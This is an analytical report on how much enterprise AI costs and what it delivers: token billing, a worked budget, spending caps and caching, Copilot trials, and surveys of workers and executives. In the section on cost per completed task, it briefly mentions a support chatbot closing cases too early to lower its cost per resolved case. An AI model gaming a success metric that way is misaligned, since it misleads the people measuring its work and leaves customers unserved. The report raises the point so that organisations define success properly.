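Moving to a plan that charges separately for tokens can multiply a bill even if staff use the model no more than before. *AI will get cheaper. Enterprise AI bills probably won’t* (Murphy, 2026) describes Pylon, a customer-support software company whose annual Anthropic bill was about $400,000. Pylon would have to move to such a plan once it passed 150 seats, and it expected its annual bill to rise to $1.4 million. At 150 seats, the monthly bill per seat would rise from about $220 to $780. Pylon introduced spending limits and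 began requiring approval for extra use.

OpenAI has made a similar change. Its help pages now list token prices for use inside ChatGPT as well as for the API. Metered billing does benefit employers with many light users, because those employers no longer pay for unused allowances.

TechInformed, a technology news site, reports a Ramp finding that the median business billed by usage spends about 11 times as much a year on AI products built into other software as one that pays only by seat. Firms with heavy workloads are more likely to need products that charge by use, so the finding does not mean that switching to usage billing raises costs 11 times.

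### A monthly budget for two employees

The following budget uses Claude Opus 5.5 at December 2026 list prices and a month of 22 working days. It leaves out seat fees.

The first employee uses a chat window and asks 20 questions a day. Each request contains 3,000 input tokens, including the earlier conversation, and produces 800 output tokens, including reasoning.

The second employee gives a coding agent ten tasks a day, and the agent calls the model 40 times for each. A task begins with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. Each step adds 2,000 more: the model writes 500, and the rest are test results and files. The agent sends 98,000 tokens in the last call and about 2.4 million over the whole task.

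The discount for cached input makes this affordable. Anthropic charges 25 per cent more than the normal input price to store text for five minutes, which comes to $5 per million tokens on Opus 5.5. Reading it back costs 20 cents per million.

| Per working day | Chat user | Coding agent user |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 20 | 400 |
| New input | 60,000 tokens, $0.24 | 980,000 tokens, $4.90 |
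| Cached input | None | 22.6 million tokens, $4.52 |
| Output | 16,000 tokens, $0.32 | 200,000 tokens, $4.00 |
| Total per day | $0.56 | $13.42 |
| Total per month | $12 | $295 |

The coding agent user costs 24 times as much as the chat user. In an organisation with 800 chat users and 200 coding agent users, the monthly bill would be about $69,000, with coding agents accounting for 86 per cent of it. The bill would rise by 14 per cent if every chat user asked twice as many questions, and by 41 per cent if 100 chat users switched to coding agents.

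The coding agent user's cost depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the coding agent user | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol instead of Opus 5.5 | $148 |
| No change | $295 |
| Twice as many output tokens | $383 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 instead of Opus 5.5 | $491 |
| 80 steps per task instead of 40 | $712 |
| 50 tasks a day instead of ten | $1,477 |
| No caching | $2,165 |

The row for GPT-6.2 Sol assumes that OpenAI applies the same 25 per cent surcharge for storing text as it does for GPT-6 Sol. The row for extra output assumes that the agent does not send the additional reasoning back to the model.

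Caching has the largest effect on the total, changing it by a factor of seven. Engineers can largely settle the caching assumption in advance by choosing a tool that caches properly and checking the first week's bill. The number of tasks is harder to predict, because an employee who learns to run five agents at once can increase their bill fivefold without approval. Doubling the number of steps more than doubles the cost, because later steps send the most text.

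The bill varies less between models than list prices do. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much as Opus 5.5 for new input and output, but the bill is only two-thirds higher because cached text costs 20 cents per million tokens on both.

Chat can also become expensive if people attach long documents. If the chat user asked all 20 questions about a 40,000-token report and the application sent the whole report each time without caching, the monthly cost would rise from $12 to $83.

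Real bills are similar in size. Section's *How much are companies spending on AI inference?* analyses October 2026 billing data from companies that use Section's software for managing AI adoption. They spent an average of $150 per paid user. Technical teams had a median of about $290 per person, and finance, legal and HR teams about $35. The top 5 per cent of users typically accounted for 35 to 50 per cent of the bill, and some people cost ten or a hundred times the average. Multiplying $150 by a company's headcount could therefore give a budget that is far too high or far too low.

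### Uber's cap

In early 2026, some companies encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible. Landymore (2026) reports in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* that Amazon ranked employees by token use and that Meta considered AI use in performance reviews. Both companies had dropped their leaderboards by June. Such a ranking rewards waste as readily as skill, because an employee can climb it by leaving an agent to work on something useless.

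Uber had a leaderboard too. It urged staff to use AI "as much as possible", according to The American Bazaar, and in April its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, disclosed that the company had used up its annual AI budget in four months, three times the planned rate. Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget* reports that Naga attributed the overrun partly to growing use of Claude Code, and that 95 per cent of Uber's engineers used such tools.

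Uber limits each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, according to a spokesperson's statement in Bloomberg's *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget* (2026). An engineer who uses both Cursor and Claude Code can therefore spend $3,000 a month. Many later accounts wrongly describe the limit as $1,500 per employee across all tools. The cap covers only agentic coding software, and employees can ask permission to exceed it.

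Willison calculated that an engineer using two tools could spend $36,000 a year under the cap, about 11 per cent of the $330,000 median pay package for an Uber software engineer in the United States. CloudEagle's *Uber Burned Through Its 2026 AI Budget in Four Months* (2026) puts the API cost at Uber at $500 to $2,000 a month per engineer, so many engineers would never reach the cap.

### The top 1 per cent and OpenAI's researchers

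The often-repeated figure of $7,500 per employee per month comes from Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, which gives it as $7,449. It applies only to the 1 per cent of firms that spend most on AI per employee, out of more than 70,000 American businesses. The figure was almost the same in July, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026), but had risen by October.

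| Firms, by AI spending per employee | Original report | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 per cent | $7,449 a month | $10,200 a month |
| Top 10 per cent | $611 | $801 |
| Median firm | $11.38 | $16.32 |

In October the top group spent 625 times as much per employee as the median firm. Kharazian says its members are largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Ramp counts API tokens as well as subscriptions and coding tools, so the total may include tokens that a start-up buys to run a product for its customers. A 20-person company with a popular AI product could therefore show very high spending per employee.

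A survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026) suggests that Ramp's median is realistic. More than half of the firms expected to spend no more than $200 per employee on AI in 2026, or about $17 a month. The top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800 per employee.

OpenAI's researchers use far more than any of these firms. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) put the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day at list prices. That is $52,800 over a month of 22 working days, about 180 times as much as the coding agent user in the budget. OpenAI does not pay list prices to run its own models, so its actual cost is probably much lower.

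The number has also grown quickly. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported a median of just over $600 a day for mid-August, with the 90th percentile above $7,000. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds growth fast enough to account for the difference. Some of the increase may come from researchers moving to more expensive models, which raises the value of their use at list prices even if they send no more tokens.

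OpenAI defines "researcher" broadly and includes people who build research infrastructure or manage projects. But all of them work at a company that is trying to automate AI research, and in August its agents did 3.1 working days of effort for each day of human labour. Their spending may indicate what agents could cost elsewhere in a few years, but it would be a poor basis for next year's budget at a bank.

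### Controls that leave the work unchanged

Caching saves the most in the budget above, cutting the coding agent user's bill by 86 per cent. The model receives the same text, so staff lose nothing. Caching saves money the first time a passage is reused, because storing the passage and reading it once costs less than sending it twice at full price.

Engineers can lose the saving from caching through small mistakes. Caching normally requires the beginning of each prompt to stay identical, so an application that puts the current time in the first line may have to store everything again at every call. Pauses can also lose the saving. If an agent waits ten minutes for somebody to approve its last step, the five-minute cache will have expired, and sending the 98,000 tokens again costs 49 cents instead of 2. An organisation could pay for one-hour storage at twice the input price, but it should not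 discourage people from reading what they approve to keep the cache from expiring.

Batch processing halves the price of work that can wait. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, notes that OpenAI offers the same discount through its Flex service. Anthropic lets customers combine batch and caching discounts. The invented bank could cut its weekly spending on reading loan files from $100 to $50 if its analysts can start with the previous day's summaries.

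Batch processing suits agents badly because each step depends on the previous answer, so a 40-step task could wait 40 times. A finance department that pushed too much work into batches would also delay decisions worth more than the cost of the tokens, such as a loan offer to a customer who is comparing banks.

### Cheaper models for easier tasks

Moving every coding task from Opus 5.5 to GPT-6.2 Sol would halve the bill, and moving half of them would save a quarter. Factory, an AI coding company, says its software cuts costs by the same 25 per cent, without losing performance, by choosing the cheapest capable model for each task. SmarterX, which reports the claim, gives no independent test of it.

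Using a cheaper model saves little per task compared with an engineer's pay. A coding task costs $1.34 on Opus 5.5 and 67 cents on GPT-6.2 Sol, a saving of 67 cents. At Uber's median package, an engineer costs about $156 an hour, so the saving covers about 15 seconds of the engineer's time. If the engineer spends an extra half a minute correcting the cheaper model's work, the company loses money.

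Cheaper models make more sense where nobody reviews each answer. Between June and October, customer service and support rose from 0.8 to 13.3 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to departments, and Kharazian expects fast, inexpensive models to suit much of that work. A company still needs to test them, because customers who get wrong answers from a chatbot turn to human staff or to competitors.

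Software that switches models during a task can also waste the cache, since the new model has to process all the earlier text itself. At the end of the example coding task, the input for the first call to GPT-6.2 Sol would cost about 25 cents, compared with 2 cents if the software stayed with Opus. It is better to choose the model before the task begins.

### Caps, charges and approval

A spending cap mainly affects the heaviest users. Suppose 100 engineers spend an average of $295 a month and the top five account for 40 per cent of the total, or $2,360 each. A monthly cap of $1,500 per person would save $4,300 a month, about 15 per cent of the bill, without affecting the other 95.

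Those five people might be the company's most productive engineers, or one of them might have an agent stuck in a loop, but the cap applies either way. At Uber's pay, an engineer who loses half a day waiting for permission costs the company about $625, a large part of the $860 the cap saves on that person. Uber's separate limits make this loss less likely, since the engineer can switch to another tool, but they also reduce the saving.

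Warnings before the limit is reached and quick exceptions would preserve more of the useful work. Administrators could use Anthropic's running count of working days lost to spending limits to judge whether they have set the cap too low. A daily alert would help with faulty agents, which can run up a month's worth of charges in a weekend. Landymore mentions one employee who spent more than $150,000 in a month, but does not establish how much of it was waste.

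Some organisations charge each department for its AI use. This gives the manager who knows the work a reason to question the bill, though it saves nothing by itself. The charge should be based on tokens rather than headcount. At one company in Section's data, the legal team had more AI users than any other department but accounted for only 3 per cent of the spending. If finance had divided the bill by number of users, the lawyers would have paid for the programmers' agents and might reasonably have cancelled their own access.

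Charging departments for their AI use can also discourage work that benefits other departments. The legal department may not want to pay for a tool that helps the sales team finish contracts sooner if sales gets the credit. A central fund can cover shared tools and early experiments until the organisation knows who benefits from them.

Approval makes the most sense for large single jobs. If the bank wanted Opus 5.5 to read an archive of one million loan files at 40,000 tokens each, the input alone would cost $160,000. Running 1,000 files first would cost $160 for input and show whether the results were useful. The approver could then ask whether the bank needs the whole archive read, or whether the job can run in batches for half the price.

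The cost threshold for reviewing a job has to be high enough to justify the reviewers' time. If two managers each spend half an hour reviewing a $50 job, their time might cost $100. A low threshold would also create another queue like the one the bank's analysts faced before the model was approved, and staff could avoid review by splitting a large job into small ones.

### Cost per completed task

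A model with a higher price per token can cost less per task, as the earlier comparison of Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 showed. Failed attempts and the time people spend checking also add to the cost.

If a person checks every attempt and the model tries again after a failure, the average cost is:

cost per completed task = (tokens per attempt + checking per attempt, both in dollars) ÷ success rate

Suppose one model costs 67 cents per attempt and succeeds 60 per cent of the time, while another costs $1.34 and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. On token cost alone, the first is cheaper, at $1.12 per success against $1.49. But if an engineer on $156 an hour spends five minutes checking each attempt, the first costs about $23 per success and the second about $16, nearly a third less.

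The formula assumes that the checker catches every failure and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. But a model that fails on a difficult task will often fail again, and a mistake the checker misses can cost far more than the attempt. The calculation should also include time spent guiding an agent while it works. OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of its agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

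Murphy, who runs the translation company Smartling, recommends measures such as the cost per successfully resolved customer-support case. He notes that a cheaper translation has little value if correcting it costs as much as it saved. Smartling sells AI translation, so he benefits when customers consider more than the token price, but his argument applies to any supplier.

The organisation has to define success before it counts results. A chatbot can lower its cost per resolved case by closing cases too early, so a support department might count only cases that customers do not reopen within a week. The organisation also needs the old cost for comparison, including staff time, and can measure it only before everyone has changed how they work. Some work, such as exploring an idea that turns out to be wrong, has no countable result. A manager could give such work a fixed budget and review what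 people learned, because a target for completed tasks would push them towards easy ones.

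## Measuring what access does for workers' output

An AI supplier's invoice shows how many tokens staff used, but not whether they got more work done. The most reliable way to find out is to give some workers a licence, withhold it from similar workers, and compare the two groups. Researchers have followed thousands of office workers since 2023, often in studies of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft applications such as Outlook, Teams and Word. They have good evidence that people with a licence spend less time on some tasks, but much weaker evidence that office workers in general produce more when they have access.

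### Designing a fair comparison

Volunteers might outperform their colleagues even without a licence. An organisation can avoid this problem by recruiting more volunteers than it has licences and allocating the licences by lottery. Apart from the licence, volunteers who receive one then differ from those who don't only by chance, and with enough people those differences become small.

The analysis should keep everyone in the group the lottery assigned them to, including people who never opened the tool. The resulting estimate, called the intention-to-treat effect, is the change in output an employer can expect from handing out licences. Comparing people who used the tool with people who didn't would reintroduce selection bias, because keen staff use it more.

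Records of finished work, with a check on its quality, are better evidence of workers' output than their own estimates of time saved. Asking for estimates is easy, but workers have to guess how long the work would have taken without the tool.

The measure of output has to suit the work. The 25 analysts at the invented bank read 500 loan files a week because the bank receives 500 applications, so even an excellent model could not raise that number. The bank would learn more by measuring the hours they spend on each file, the time customers wait for a decision and the number of debts the analysts miss.

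The bank's team is also too small for a precise answer. Suppose analysts average two hours per file, with a standard deviation of 0.3 hours between analysts' averages. A trial with 12 analysts in one group and 13 in the other would have a margin of error of about 12 per cent, so it could easily miss a 10 per cent improvement. With 500 people in each group, the margin would be about 2 per cent. The bank could narrow the margin by comparing each analyst with their own earlier speed, but researchers usually need to study large employers, or many employers together.

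### Copilot licences at 66 firms

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Between September 2023 and October 2024, each firm recruited staff who relied heavily on Microsoft's office software and gave Copilot to a random half of them for at least six months. Microsoft's systems recorded when people opened emails, joined meetings and edited documents, but the researchers could not see what anyone wrote. Three of the four authors work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

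| Weekly measure | Average before the trial | Effect of receiving a licence | Estimated effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours |
| Email conversations answered | 13.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Time in Teams meetings | 5.2 hours | +0.1 hours | +0.2 hours |
| Time in Word | 1.6 hours | +0.1 hours | +0.2 hours |
| Documents completed | 0.76 | +0.03 | +0.07 |

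Only the fall in email time is too large for chance to explain easily. The last two rows cover the 2,525 workers who already used Word regularly.

Regular use means using Copilot in at least half the weeks. To estimate the time regular users saved, Dillon and colleagues in effect divide the 1.3 hours by the extra share of workers who became regular users because they won the lottery. Their figures put that share at about 36 per cent, which gives about 3.6 hours (1.29 ÷ 0.36). The method assumes that people who used Copilot less often saved no time. If they did save a little, the true figure for regular users is below 3.6 hours. The 1.3 hours is the better guide for an employer deciding whether to buy licences, because the employer cannot count on everyone becoming a regular user.

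Workers answered about as many email conversations as before, so they did not save time by ignoring their email. However, the researchers counted only the time emails were open in Outlook, so they would have missed any time workers spent reading email summaries in Copilot's separate chat window.

The trial shows little about what people did with the time. Regular users gained four hours a week of what Dillon and colleagues call concentration time, defined as blocks of at least 30 minutes without email activity, so much of this gain is the same finding measured another way. Documents with several authors took about 42 hours less from creation to completion for workers with a licence, down from an average of 288 hours. These workers also completed slightly more of these documents, about one extra per person every year and a half.

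*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier analysis of 56 firms in the experiment, found that workers with access created modestly more Word documents. In the larger analysis, the increase in completed documents is too small to distinguish from zero. Workers may have started more documents without finishing more, or the earlier result may have been partly due to chance.

Meetings did not get shorter, although Copilot was most popular in Teams, where it can summarise a discussion. Dillon and colleagues suggest that one person can change how they handle email, but a team has to agree to change its meetings. At the time, Microsoft limited each firm to 300 licences, and for the typical worker only about 12 per cent of close colleagues had one. The researchers found no clear difference between workers with more licensed colleagues and those with fewer. Even in the group with more, an average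 of only 37 per cent of colleagues had access, so the trial cannot show what happens when a whole department gets the tool.

The share of weeks in which licensed workers opened Copilot ranged from 6 per cent at the firm with the lowest use to 75 per cent at the firm with the highest. A worker's firm explained 26 per cent of the variation in use, compared with 12 per cent for the worker's earlier habits and less than 5 per cent for the industry. Training and management may account for the differences between firms, but the researchers had no data on either. A trial may therefore show little effect on output only because few people used the tool.

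### Counting finished work

Software companies already keep records of completed tasks, which makes output easier to count. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company each gave a random group of developers a coding assistant that suggested code as they typed. Across 4,867 developers, those with access completed 26 per cent more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 46 per cent. Less experienced developers used the assistant more and gained more from it.

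A rise in completed tasks is better evidence of output than a fall in email time, but it is imperfect. Developers can finish more tasks by dividing the work into smaller pieces, and the count does not show how much of the code somebody later had to repair.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble to work on real product development problems alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI. People working alone with AI performed as well as pairs without it. This effect was much larger than any in the Copilot trial.

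Part of the reason may be that the researchers in the Procter & Gamble study chose the task, so everyone with AI had a problem it could help with and time to work on it. The office workers in the Copilot trial had to discover where it helped, between meetings and other duties. The Procter & Gamble result is useful for judging what AI can do on that kind of work, but a firm that bought everyone a licence should expect a smaller average gain.

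### Three British government evaluations

The UK government gave Copilot to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations between September 30 and December 31, 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) estimates that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. Officials asked users to choose a range for the time they saved each day, such as less than five minutes or more than an hour, and used the middle of each range to calculate the average. They counted the top range as 60 minutes and had no comparison group.

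Only 7,115 licence holders answered, and they were probably keener on Copilot than the rest. Of those who answered, 2 per cent had never used it, whereas about 20 per cent of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who did not answer had saved nothing, the average would fall to about nine minutes. Some of them surely benefited, so nine minutes is too low, but 26 minutes is probably too high for the average licence holder.

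The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) took part in that trial and ran its own until March 2025. It gave 3,549 licences to head-office staff who volunteered or whose colleagues nominated them. *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compares 1,716 of these users with 2,535 staff who had no licence. Both groups reported how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information.

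The department's main estimate is that Copilot saves users 19 minutes a day. The unadjusted estimate was 10 minutes, and adjusting for grade, age, type of job and similar factors raised it only to 11 or 12. It reached 19 when the analysts also adjusted for people's interest in AI. They reason that enthusiasts spend longer on these tasks anyway, perhaps because they enjoy experimenting, so the unadjusted comparison understates the time Copilot saves.

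This may be correct, but the analysts measured interest in AI after users had spent months with Copilot. Having a licence can make people more interested, and adjusting for interest can then distort the estimate. The department could have avoided this problem by measuring everyone's interest before it handed out the licences, or by choosing the recipients by lottery.

The 19-minute figure is also hard to interpret. The analysts made separate estimates for the eight tasks, ranging from 9 minutes a day for meeting notes to 26 for searches. These average 19 minutes but add up to 155. By these estimates, a person who did all eight tasks would save more than two and a half hours a day, yet only 30 per cent of users said they saved more than one hour. Many people probably do only some of the tasks on a given day, and few can remember to the minute how long they spent on each.

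The Department for Business and Trade gave about 70 per cent of its 1,000 Copilot licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff, to make the group more like the department as a whole. It did not follow a comparable random group without licences, so the random selection cannot show what Copilot caused. For a week, users recorded in a diary how long each task took and their guess at how long it would have taken without Copilot. The department received 300 usable diaries, about 54 of them from randomly chosen staff.

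The Department for Business and Trade then corrected the diaries in a way other employers could copy. It counted the time as a loss if somebody threw away Copilot's output or did a task only because they had Copilot. The figures below come from its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025).

| Task | Hours saved per task, as reported | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
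| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The correction removes most of the reported saving on data analysis and brainstorming. It may go too far, since a task that somebody did only because Copilot made it easy could still be worth doing. An official who analyses a spreadsheet that nobody had time for before spends extra time, but may find something useful.

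The department also watched six Copilot users and five other staff do set tasks, and an analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot. Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and took 13 minutes, compared with 42 for the other staff. They were slower at data analysis in Excel, taking 25 minutes compared with 21, and less accurate, scoring 1.5 out of 5 compared with 2.7. They made slides almost eight minutes faster but scored 1.5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for the other staff. With so few people, differences in skill could explain any of these results. Still, a Copilot user who recorded the slide task in a diary would have reported a time saving, even though a colleague might later have had to redo the slides.

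The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had improved productivity, and colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement. The department had not made productivity a main aim and collected little data on it, so the question remains open.

Both departments took part in the cross-government trial, so the three evaluations do not independently confirm one another. The firms' trial is a better check. Its saving of 1.3 hours a week on email is about 16 minutes a day, which makes a total of 26 minutes a day across all tasks believable for active users. The Department for Work and Pensions estimated a saving of 25 minutes a day on writing emails alone. Its users may have saved more because 65 per cent of them used Copilot daily, or they may have overestimated their savings.

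### Employer support in Denmark

These trials cover one product, usually for six months or less. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, the March 2026 RFBerlin paper cited in the section on staff access, covers all AI chatbots and many more workers. Economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots could save time, including accountants, software developers and teachers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours.

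The share of workers who had used a chatbot at work varied with what their employer did.

| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Provided a company chatbot only | 57% |
| Provided training only | 69% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Daily use was 7 per cent where employers did nothing and 28 per cent where they did all three. In the latter group, 19 per cent reported saving more than an hour a day. RFBerlin's summary of the research specifies that this means per day of usage, so someone who used a chatbot once a week and saved more than an hour that day could count.

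Of the three measures, providing a company chatbot was the least strongly linked to use, although it is the one that requires a contract and a security review. Encouragement costs almost nothing once a tool is available. An organisation that spends months approving a chatbot and then announces it in one email may find that employees rarely use it.

Employers may not have caused the differences in the table. Managers may encourage chatbots because their staff already use them, and people who like AI may prefer to work for managers who encourage it. Humlum and Vestergaard did compare workers of similar age, sex and experience in the same occupation. They also found that firms' age, size, productivity and other observable features explained only 1.3 per cent of the variation in encouragement within occupations, so these features cannot account for the pattern.

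The workers also reported what their employer did, and a frequent user is more likely to remember an encouraging message. The economists checked this by using co-workers' answers instead and found similar results. An employer with many offices could settle the other doubts by choosing at random which offices start the training and encouragement first.

### Unchanged pay and hours

Humlum and Vestergaard then looked for effects on earnings and hours. They compared chatbot users with non-users before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, following them until December 2024. Users earned about 9 per cent more than non-users if their employer encouraged use and 4 per cent more if it did not, but both gaps existed before ChatGPT.

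After the release, users' pay and hours changed no differently from other people's. The estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects above 2 per cent. The economists also found no effect on the pay of people who used chatbots daily, or of those who said they saved more than an hour a day. Ninety-eight per cent of users told the researchers that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

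Productivity may still have risen. If chatbots raised a worker's output by 3 per cent and the employer passed on a third of the gain, pay would rise by 1 per cent, which is too little for the study to rule out. Employers may also pass on nothing. Danish teachers' pay depends largely on collective agreements, so a teacher who prepares lessons faster earns the same. Software developers negotiate individually, and the study found no clear effect on their pay either, though its estimates for single occupations are less precise.

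Hours worked are also a poor measure of how access affects output. Of the chatbot users, 85 per cent said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and they would work the same hours whether or not those tasks were valuable. Others might take some of the benefit as a less stressful day, which does not appear in payroll records.

Part of the saved time may also go into work that chatbots create. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 12 per cent of users reported new work because of them. About a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10 per cent had extra work, largely from monitoring and responding to their pupils' use of AI. Researchers who ask only users how much time they save will miss this extra work.

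Workers may also overestimate their savings. The Danish records rule out large average changes in users' pay or working hours, relative to other workers, by the end of 2024. They cannot show whether the gain was imagined or was real but kept by the employer, because the economists had company accounts only up to 2022. Telling the remaining explanations apart would require data on what the firms produced, or at least on what their executives observed.

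### Barriers that workers report

A year earlier, in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) had examined why people did not use a tool they expected to help them. They surveyed 18,000 people in the same 11 occupations between November 2023 and January 2024. On average, workers thought ChatGPT could halve the time they needed for about a third of their tasks. Even among workers who expected this saving on a given task, only about 23 per cent planned to use ChatGPT for it in the next two weeks.

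The researchers asked the others why not. The most common answers were a need for training (42 per cent) and employers' restrictions (36 per cent). Fewer than 9 per cent feared losing their job or becoming dependent on the technology. Barriers affected 82 per cent of financial advisers who expected large savings, compared with 35 per cent of software developers. Advisers handle confidential data, so some of their employers' restrictions may have been sensible. Women cited a need for training more often than men did, while men more often cited employers' restrictions and confidentiality.

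These answers are not a reliable guide to conditions in 2026. Many employers restricted ChatGPT soon after its release, but by late 2024 outright bans were rare in the same occupations. The reported need for training may also partly reflect a reluctance to start. People who had tried ChatGPT were less likely to report this need, although 13 per cent of those who had used it and expected it to halve their time still said they needed training first.

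In an experiment within the survey, the researchers showed a randomly chosen group of workers expert estimates of how much time ChatGPT could save in their jobs. These workers became more optimistic and remained so two weeks later, but they used ChatGPT no more than the others did.

The result suggests that ignorance of the benefits was not the main obstacle, which fits what workers said about training and restrictions. Humlum and Vestergaard go further and conclude that these or other barriers caused the low use. But they varied only the information, and two weeks is a short time to change a habit. To learn how much a restriction reduces output, an employer would have to lift it for a random group of staff and compare their output with everyone else's.

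Information changed firms' behaviour in an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. All the firms received API credits, access to leading models and technical training, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. The researchers also told a randomly chosen group how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. *Mapping AI into Production* reports that this group found 44 per cent more uses for AI than the rest.

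Differences between the two experiments could explain their results. The Danish workers learned how much time ChatGPT could save but still needed training or permission, whereas the start-ups learned where to apply AI and could do so at once. Because every start-up had the models, their result shows that firms with full access can still overlook many uses. A large employer that lifts its restrictions may therefore need to show staff examples from their own kind of work. Staff at the Department for Work and Pensions asked for such examples, and some wanted separate training sessions for each type of job.

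### Trials with agents

Most of these results concern chatbots and assistants that workers used between 2023 and early 2025. They cannot show whether the time an agent saves outweighs the time spent checking its work and the damage its mistakes can do.

Researchers have started to test agents inside large companies. They often register such trials publicly beforehand, which makes it harder for them to change the outcome they measure after seeing the results. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work* is the registry entry for a ten-day experiment that a large enterprise planned for February 2026. The experiment compares ways of designing agents, including building them around local knowledge, and measures quality as well as productivity. The entry contains no results.

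A longer trial began at a large consulting firm in July 2026 and will run until July 2027. Researchers from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Harvard Business School plan to study what happens when employees build and train their own agents (*Creating AI Coworkers*, 2026).

A third registration, *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, has the most useful outcome measures, though not all of its tools are agents. A large technology company randomly assigned a set of AI tools to sales and support staff, including assistants that listen to live calls. The researchers plan to measure how often staff pitch a product, how often they win the sale, how satisfied customers are, and whether they return. A company can take the first two measures from its own sales records without asking staff to estimate the time they saved.

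Long trials are especially hard to run on AI because the tool changes before they end. A supplier that released a new version every 70 days, Anthropic's recent interval, would release about five during the consulting firm's trial. If the firm keeps the original model, its results will be out of date, and if it upgrades, the researchers will be measuring a mixture of models.

Organisations could measure the effect of access on output more quickly by using their own rollouts. Many already open a new model to staff in stages, because engineers cannot connect everyone at once. If an organisation chooses the order by lottery, it can compare the output of staff who have access with that of staff still waiting. It can repeat this with each new version, with little extra effort beyond keeping good records of the work.

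## Looking for the gains in firms' results

If staff save an hour or two a week, their firm should eventually sell more with the same people, or sell as much with fewer. Economists can look for this in sales per employee, but company accounts are published late and do not separate the effect of AI from that of other changes. So researchers have asked executives how much of the change in sales per employee they attribute to AI.

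### Executives in four countries

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Sixty-nine per cent of the firms used some form of AI, but 89 per cent reported that it had made no difference to sales per employee over the previous three years. The average gain was 0.29 per cent. The 89 per cent comes from the text revised in March, while the abstract on the National Bureau of Economic Research website puts the share seeing no effect at "over 80%".

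The 89 per cent appears to include firms that do not use AI. If it includes all of them, about 84 per cent of firms that use AI saw no effect, and the average gain among users was 0.42 per cent.

Central banks ran three of the four panels and a university ran the Australian one. In the American and British panels, respondents are unpaid and staff check who they are, which matters because paid online surveys of executives attract impostors. The answers are still rough, because executives chose only between no effect, a small effect (under 5 per cent) and a large one. The researchers counted a small effect as 2.5 per cent and a large one as 7.5. An executive whose firm had gained half a per cent might well have chosen "no effect". If every firm in that group had gained 0.5 per cent, the overall average would be about 0.7 per cent.

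The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, almost five times the past gain but still less than half a per cent a year. American executives expected 2.3 per cent, British executives 1.9, and German and Australian executives 0.9. Sixty per cent of all firms expected no effect.

Yotzov and colleagues trust these forecasts partly because their panels have predicted sales well, but in one of their charts, firms that expected 10 percentage points more sales growth than others achieved only about five points more. Executives also have no experience of forecasting AI's effects over three years, as they do with next year's sales. American employees who answered the same questions expected a gain of only 0.9 per cent, though they gave a higher estimate than executives of how much AI had already helped.

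### American finance chiefs and the productivity paradox

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 American financial executives at about the same time. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". About 59 per cent of firms had invested in AI in 2025 and 85 per cent expected to in 2026, but the median large firm (at least 500 employees) planned to spend $258 per employee in 2026. In the budget given earlier, one coding agent user costs more than that in a month. Subscriptions, services and training made up 54 per cent of large firms' planned spending and 65 per cent of small firms'.

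Baslandze and colleagues measured productivity in two ways. They asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and subtracted one from the other:

implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

A firm that earned 1.5 per cent more with 0.3 per cent fewer staff would have gained 1.8 per cent. On this measure, the average gain was 0.6 per cent in 2025, and executives expected 1.8 per cent in 2026. Gains were larger in finance and in services that employ many graduates than in manufacturing, construction and other services. Executives in the first two sectors expected gains of more than 2 per cent in 2026.

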